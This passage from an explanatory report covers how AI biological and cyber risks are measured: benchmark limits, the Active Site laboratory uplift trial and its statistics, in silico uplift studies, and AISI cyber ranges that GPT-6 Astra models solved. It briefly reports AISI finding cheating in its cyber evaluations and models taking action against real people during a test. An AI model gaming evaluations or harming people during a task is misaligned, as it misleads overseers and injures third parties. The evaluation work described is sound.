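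Low scores on OpenAI's more advanced tests are more useful. These tests concern its Critical threshold, which a model reaches if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Four tests ask models to predict laboratory results, most of them from unpublished data that the models cannot have memorised. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold set for each test, even in a version trained not to refuse. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these score thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For three of them, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

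A low score can also come from a bad test. In an older OpenAI test, the model had to pick which one of five proteins would bind to a target, so random guessing would score 20 percent on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0 percent, below the 7.6 percent of its less capable predecessor. The newer model is unlikely to have known less about proteins, and OpenAI has retired the test.

### Why low and high scores differ as evidence

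Ho and Berg consider a poor result on these benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little biological risk. They call a strong result "highly ambiguous" because an attack takes more than knowledge.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, meaning that it could help a novice through every step of making a weapon. Suppose also that 95 percent of dangerous models would outscore the experts on an exam, as would 20 percent of other models. A score below the experts' would lower that chance to 1.5 percent, and a score above it would raise it to 54 percent. But if exams became so easy that 80 percent of other models also outscored the experts, a high score would raise the chance only from 20 to 23 percent.

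These figures are invented, but they describe the present situation fairly well. Almost every leading model now passes, so a pass is little evidence of whether a person could make a weapon with the model's help. Still, the developer can no longer use a low score to support its inability argument. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and says that laboratory studies may eventually change this conclusion.

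Ho and Berg give the VCT more weight than other exams because it is difficult and covers practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. They think models' success on it makes it more credible that models could seriously help amateurs, but they remain sceptical of drawing that conclusion from multiple-choice questions.

### What the questions leave out

Written exams do not test hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that neither the VCT nor LAB-Bench captures the physical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work. It is uncertain how much the need for this skill protects the public. Ho and Berg found that expert virologists did not rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and some practical knowledge can be put into words.

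The exams hardly cover *materials and equipment* either. A well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. But many people already work in one, and a model's advice might be the one thing they lack.

Long projects demand months of planning and persistence, while an exam question takes minutes. They also include steps outside the laboratory. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood than design and production. The article gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made a nerve agent but released it so crudely in Tokyo in 1995 that far fewer people died than might have. Some newer tests cover longer stretches of work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated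 laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone.

Of the factors these tests omit, the user's ability to recognise a wrong answer is the hardest to judge. Suppose a project involves five problems, and a model that scores 61 percent on the VCT has a 61 percent chance of answering each one correctly. A user who always accepts the first answer solves all five about 8 percent of the time. A user who notices each wrong answer and can ask up to three times per problem solves all five about 74 percent of the time, assuming each new answer is independent of the last. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so asking again helps less than this. Even so, the same score can correspond to very different levels of danger, depending on how well the user recognises errors.

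Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. They could use the model's confidence in its answers as a guide, but that confidence may be least reliable on practical questions. On WMDP-Bio, 4 percent of the answers that the non-generative model gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. On a small set of questions about planning DNA cloning, half of such answers were wrong, though there were so few that the true error rate could be anywhere from 9 to 91 percent.

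### Computer-based tasks and laboratory results

Computer-based tasks are closer to real work because the model has to produce something that works. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. They then ran one OpenAI model's robot scripts in three laboratory experiments, and the robot assembled the expected DNA.

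This is direct evidence that a score on a computer-based test can carry over to the laboratory, although it covers only one step, performed by a machine. The screening task shows that a high score can overstate practical danger. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually found a way past one commercial screening program, but SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. An answer from GPT-6 Astra later earned full marks, but expert reviewers doubted its efficiency and reliability.

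So far, models' scores on biology tests seem only weakly linked to how much they help people in the laboratory. In the largest laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage, even though such models already beat experts on several exams. Novices' poor manual skills may be only part of the reason. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' conversations with the models found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Novices also have to work out what to ask and which details to mention, whereas exam questions include the relevant details and often the possible answers.

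*BioTIER* (2026) also notes a gap between benchmark knowledge and laboratory capability, but considers laboratory studies too slow and expensive to replace tests of the models themselves. To convert exam scores into laboratory success rates, researchers would need results from people working with several models of different strengths. The trial tested only one generation of models, so it cannot show how much a rise from 52 to 61 percent on the VCT changes what a person could do in a laboratory.

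## Trials of people working with and without AI

Trials can directly measure uplift, which is how much an AI model helps people succeed at a task, whereas exams measure what the model knows. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and the internet, give a comparable group the internet alone, and compare their success rates. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large enough difference is good evidence that AI caused it.

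The early trials tested only written work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans from teams with a language model and those from teams with only the internet. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave biologists and students at most a mild gain in accuracy on questions about making biological threats. The few studies that put people in a laboratory were short or had no more than about ten participants.

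### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger laboratory trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone with little or no laboratory practice who may still know some biology. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

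The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Those in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and switch between them. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial comes close to measuring their effect without safeguards. For the other group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and neither could use email or messaging.

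Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in cells. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody built anything dangerous. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later exercise in measuring RNA. The researchers told participants only the goal of each task, leaving them to find a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked.

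*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues' paper on the trial, also describes the trial's protections against bias. The researchers registered their main outcome before the work began, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. Those assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by large AI companies and had a representative on the advisory board. According to the paper, funders could comment on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

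The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it achieved. Active Site's figures for each task follow, with risk ratios calculated from the underlying counts.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
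| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63 percent without it, a significant difference by the usual standard. However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. Four independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one. AI probably helped with cell culture, but this result alone does not establish it.

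People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about two people would have managed both, but five did. In the AI group, about two would again have been expected to do both by chance, and four did. The trial is therefore most informative about the average novice, whereas an attack might need only one unusually able person. Luca Righetti, a senior author, told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices deserves attention.

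### How large an effect the trial excludes

The trial had only nine full successes, so luck could easily have changed the comparison. Two more in the AI group would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters, and at the high end it would raise that chance from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fourfold or fivefold gain from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a doubling.

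The researchers had planned for a bigger effect and a higher success rate than they found. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial's power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was much lower than planned. The researchers estimated it at about 36 percent if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and 73 percent if it tripled them.

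A standard approximation gives the number of people that a trial needs in each group:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. To detect a doubling from 6 to 12 percent, a trial needs about 350 people per group. The Active Site researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and would need about 280 per group to detect the same doubling. The table gives two-sided figures for other cases.

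| Success rate without AI | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 1.4-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 350 | 1,820 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,030 |
| 20% | 80 | 440 |

If a fifth of novices could finish the tasks without AI, a trial about the size of Active Site's would detect a doubling of that rate. Researchers might therefore learn more from a longer trial, or one with slightly easier tasks, than from a larger one with a success rate as low as Active Site's.

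The trial's power corresponds to the detection rate of a capability test. If someone thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance that AI doubled a novice's odds of success and an 80 percent chance that it had no effect, a non-significant result from a test with 36 percent power should lower their probability of a doubling to about 14 percent. For a tripling, the probability would fall from 20 to about 7 percent. The actual data are somewhat more reassuring, because the AI group did slightly worse than the group without AI.

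### The pooled estimate

The paper also reports a more favourable estimate for AI, which the researchers calculated after seeing how few people finished. They combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind, including tasks outside the trial, by 1.42 (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86 percent that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

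The 1.42 estimate and the main result have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence. The main result compares how many people completed all three core tasks, a comparison the researchers chose in advance. The 1.42 is a prediction for a single typical task, from a statistical model they chose later. They tried several models and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The best guess from these data is that AI gave a modest benefit, but the probability that it gave none is still about one in seven.

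The researchers found further signs of a benefit when they divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of DNA assembly. These results overlap as evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few strong starters can raise a group's completion rates throughout. In a statistical model of how far each person progressed, the probability of a benefit was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Six days would matter little to a patient attacker, but a novice who gets past the first obstacles may be more likely to finish eventually.

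### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

How long this result stays valid depends on why AI helped so little. If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual practice, a better model would change little, but if the models misled them, the next generation could remove that obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined this question for SecureBio and RAND using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, which is choosing the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. The trial's own records suggested that this part had gone well, since 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 60 produced the right DNA, so most of the trouble seemed to arise in the hands-on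 lab work.

But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed that in their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. These 31 people, whose designs could not have worked, were among the 48 who requested materials and failed. The other 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count.

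Some of those 31 might have failed anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, and the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. As a rough estimate, on the optimistic assumption that all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with the 18 percent who did in the internet group. The AI group would then have done clearly better than the internet group, instead of slightly worse.

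Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent DNA sequences that look plausible but are wrong. Both observations are about the models' answers, and nobody yet knows how much these improvements would change what novices achieve. Still, they are a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

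Manual skill may also protect the public less than people often assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They argue from about 60 years of collective laboratory experience at SecureBio, but one result of the trial also supports them. Over half of the internet-only group mastered cell culture, although biologists traditionally learn its sterile technique and visual judgement from a mentor. The low success rates in DNA assembly and virus production fit their argument less well.

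The participants may also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, which can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

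### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the same month as the Active Site paper and reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate. Participants worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were mostly from the same generation as Active Site's, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the larger effect.

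The exact figure was 4.16, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and appears to be an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rise faster than the chance of success itself. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or about 3.5 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, above the experts' average of about 22 percent. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5 percent and novices with AI scored 25.3 percent.

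The study's samples were small for a figure stated so confidently. Ten people with non-scientific backgrounds did the exam-style tasks, so those results depend heavily on the habits of ten people. Each of them alternated between working with AI and without it, though, which compares each person with themselves and removes much of the effect of differences in ability. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long computer tasks, usually one each.

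On one long virology task, the group with AI scored 53 percent and the group without it scored 58 percent. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for this task, which probably removed much of the searching that AI would have saved them. The result is also hard to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices assisted by such models. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI averaged about 45 percent and those without it averaged about 35 percent. Someone this overconfident could waste months in a laboratory on a wrong design. The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference, since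 about 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a similarly large gain in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Writing a protocol is more realistic than taking an exam, but it still doesn't test whether the person could carry the protocol out.

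*Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory of the gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out. Novices attempted a laboratory procedure over several days, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The pilot was useful for learning how to run such a trial but too small to measure the size of the effect reliably.

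### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A risk ratio of 3.5 lies outside the Active Site trial's interval, and a fivefold gain lies well outside it.

Practical work adds more ways to fail, but these do not by themselves shrink the ratio between success rates with and without AI. If AI raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 5 to 25 percent, and one in ten people with such a plan can carry it out, the share who complete the work rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, which is still a fivefold increase. The ratio shrinks only if the obstacles affect the two groups differently, or if the groups' plans become more alike during the work.

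The two groups' plans probably became more alike. A person who writes a protocol for a test never learns whether it works, but the internet group in the laboratory had up to 156 hours, unlimited attempts, instructional videos and the results of its own failed experiments. Many people in that group may have found by trial and error what they could have learned from a model on the first day. In the Active Site data, the AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but, by the trial's count, requested the correct ones about as often as the internet group.

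The laboratory also demanded more of the user. A novice can do well in an exam by copying the model's answer, but in the laboratory, novices had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it to the model and judge the reply. The models did much better with step-by-step instructions for cell culture than with the sequence analysis that DNA assembly required.

Part of the contrast comes from expressing gains as ratios. The internet group in the study by Zhang and colleagues was only about 5 percent accurate, so there was room for accuracy to triple or quadruple. In cell culture, 55 percent of people succeeded without AI, so even a perfect assistant could not have produced a risk ratio above 1.8. AI added 23 percentage points on the virology exam and 14 in cell culture, which are much closer than the ratios of 5.4 and 1.25.

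The laboratory trial deserves more weight in judging whether a novice could make a dangerous product, because it measured whether people made something that worked. The written studies are better at showing which parts of the work AI has made easier. They are also quicker to repeat, so they may give earlier warning when a new model is much more helpful than the last.

### People who already have the skills

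Trained biologists have much of the manual skill that novices lack, so they could benefit more from good advice. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely for everyone, a novice's chance might rise from 6 to 8.4 percent and a specialist's from 40 to 56 percent. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more than novices. Torres said the field lacks good data on whether AI has the greatest effect when used by experienced biologists or by people who are unusually good at using AI.

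The available evidence on experts comes from written work. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that people with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with its Opus and Mythos models than with the internet alone. But every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. In another test, biologists used Mythos to write detailed plans for a catastrophic biological agent, and reviewers found flaws in even the best plans. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas.

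The model's errors are reassuring only if the person using it would not have found them. One critical mistake ruins the protocol in a written test, but a specialist in a laboratory might notice the failure, work out the cause and try again, and would then benefit from everything else the model got right. A trial of experts doing practical work could measure this, but nobody seems to have published one by mid-2026. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now and expects them to be much harder than trials of novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and a novel design has no established protocol to judge it against.

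Zhang and colleagues report that earlier trials at Anthropic, in which novices worked on acquiring a biological weapon, found notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They criticise previous uplift studies for their very small samples, in some cases only 8 to 10 people. With so few participants, one capable person can change the result, so such a trial gives a company a better reason for caution than for claiming that a model is safe.

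### From a trial to a real attacker

The 5 to 7 percent completion rate could overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Active Site made the work easier by providing a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, by testing the steps separately instead of as one continuous project, and by using a virus that is generally simpler to build than influenza. But the participants worked alone, stopped after eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home, and had only four hours of training in how to use AI. A determined person could spend a year on the work and learn to use the models much better.

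No publicly disclosed experiment has tested whether AI helps people make real pathogens. Hindustan Times reports that developing weapon components to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Lawful trials therefore have to use harmless substitutes, which limits how realistic they can be.

The models tested also become outdated quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, four frontier models with better biological abilities had come out. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, and no results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to be public.

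### Regular trials

In a post published by METR, one of the people who helped run the Active Site trial proposes further trials about twice a year. Companies would continue to run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would check whether those scores still correspond to practical help. Active Site's result already serves as a baseline for how novices perform without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. The result also surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

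The trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive for a biological evaluation. At the same cost per person, a trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6 percent would cost almost $9 million, though the real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

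The proposal works only where a company can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial finds a large gain a few months after a closed model's launch, the provider can tighten its safeguards. METR thinks the higher risk in the meantime may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning fails if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. Safeguards also take months to develop, so METR urges companies to build and test them before a trial shows they are needed.

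Publishers of open-weight models cannot reverse a release, so they would have to complete the trial before releasing the model. Active Site's trial took almost eight months from the first laboratory session to publication. METR says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment.

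## Simulated cyberattacks

In a cyber test, the model can carry out the attack itself, so testers can run a dozen attacks on a simulated network, called a cyber range, and get results within days. These tests also measure something closer to actual harm than biology exams do, because they show whether an attack succeeds, at least against a practice target.

### From single tasks to whole networks

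The simplest cyber tests are short tasks in which testers hide a string of text, called a flag, behind a weakness in a program or website. Returning the flag counts as proof that the model exploited the weakness. Scoring is automatic, though AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's easiest short tasks suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest typically require deep expertise. In one comparison of models, AISI used 70 of these tasks and allowed five attempts at each, with at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

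Exploit-writing tasks are closer to an attacker's work. The model must turn a flaw in real software into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner does not want. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on one such test, ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 42.4 percent on a harder test, ExploitGym. The model may have seen the older flaws discussed in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. The 39.0 percent figure is more useful to defenders because many organisations have not yet repaired recent flaws.

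Both kinds of test give the model a defined problem. In a real intrusion, the attacker has to find out what is on the network, choose a target and carry out many steps in sequence, any of which may fail. On AISI's cyber ranges, a model has to work through many such steps alone.

Small gains on single steps can produce large gains on a cyber range. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time finishes 0.95^32, or 19 percent, of its attempts. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 72 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it helps explain a difference between two OpenAI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on short tasks in simulated network attacks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,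 averaged 94 percent. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A developer that tested only short tasks could accurately report a slight improvement and miss a much larger one in attacks on a whole network.

### The effect of computing budget

A model on a range spends hours planning, running commands and reading the results. All of this uses tokens, so testers have to set a limit. In its range tests of April 2026, AISI allowed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for one attempt at a short task. The model's performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected it to rise further with more tokens.

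AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. In a later study, AISI found that raising the token budget changes measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and how fast the best models seem to improve. A failure on a cyber range therefore means little unless the testers report the budget. It means more if they show that performance stopped rising well before the budget ran out.

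### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from the first survey to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports. Its seven unfinished attempts must then have ended after about 18 steps on average.

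In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Chance could explain the newer checkpoint's improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, support the view that the newer checkpoint really was better. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs factories and power stations. No model had completed it before May, when the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

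Mythos Preview's earlier failure on Cooling Tower shows how a negative result can mislead. The model could not complete the range in April, but AISI warned against concluding that industrial systems were beyond it, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. To measure skill with industrial equipment separately, testers would have to start some runs inside the industrial part of the network.

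AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate environments for office work, system administration and research, so an intruder who controls the office computers does not automatically control the research systems. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software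 that blocks malicious programs.

The Last Ones had a built-in route to the goal, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. Specialists from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details or hints, and had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems.

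AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The table compares these results with those from the earlier ranges. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs and explains that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

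| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
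| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95 percent lower bound of about 78 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven, the bound is about 76 percent. Although these samples are small, they show that neither model's results were due to luck alone.

Press reports gave different times for the attack because some described the fastest run and others the typical one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) states that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. That was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models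 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's longest run took close to 59 hours. The costs are based on OpenAI's mid-November prices and exclude the computers that hosted the network and the system that monitored the models.

The median is the better guide to what one attempt takes, but the fastest run also matters to a defender because an attacker could start a dozen copies at once and stop them all when the first one succeeded. That would take a little over five hours and cost roughly $600 at the hourly rate of these runs, though a dozen simultaneous intrusions would also be easier to notice.

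A low token limit could have hidden all of these successes. If the fastest run cost about as much per token as the median one, it used roughly 22 million tokens. A team with a limit of 10 million would then have seen twelve failures in twelve runs. Using the usual statistics, that team would have calculated a 95 percent upper bound of 22 percent on the success rate, even though the model succeeded every time when it had enough tokens.

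How the models succeeded may matter as much as how often. They formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, supports OpenAI's decision to place both models at Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. A model that follows a route planted by a range's designers may only have recognised a familiar pattern, but the designers of Zero Energy knew of no route that the model could have recognised.

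### Caveats in both directions

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can do at least this much and probably more. But several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a well-run company.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get from them. Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but no security staff monitored or responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked poorly inside the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

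An error in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into an externally facing computer, which AISI had not intended. Mathur quotes AISI describing this starting position as "assumed compromise". The range therefore tested what a model can do once it has a foothold, and gives little evidence of whether it could have obtained one. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting positions outside and inside the network.

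The error weakens the claim that the models defeated the whole design, but it probably does not explain the gap between model generations. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same faulty network, it had the same advantage and still failed every time. The reviewers also missed the error, and real companies make configuration errors that nobody notices, so in that respect the mistake may have made the range more realistic.

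Other features of the test held the models back. AISI notes that larger budgets, better scaffolding or a person steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled operator might recognise a dead end that the model spends ten hours on. The models also had no internet access. AISI had allowed it in earlier tests to match an attacker's tools, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), but tightened access after models took action against real people during a cyber test. Safer testing can therefore make a model look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it.

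It is also unclear how Zero Energy compares with an average company. The range had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems found in most organisations. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

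AISI's "floor" is a minimum estimate of the models' capability, and it holds even though the tests had no defenders. But the models' success rate could be far lower than 100 percent against a real company with an alert security team.

### How long a failure reassures

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports. AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it forecast.

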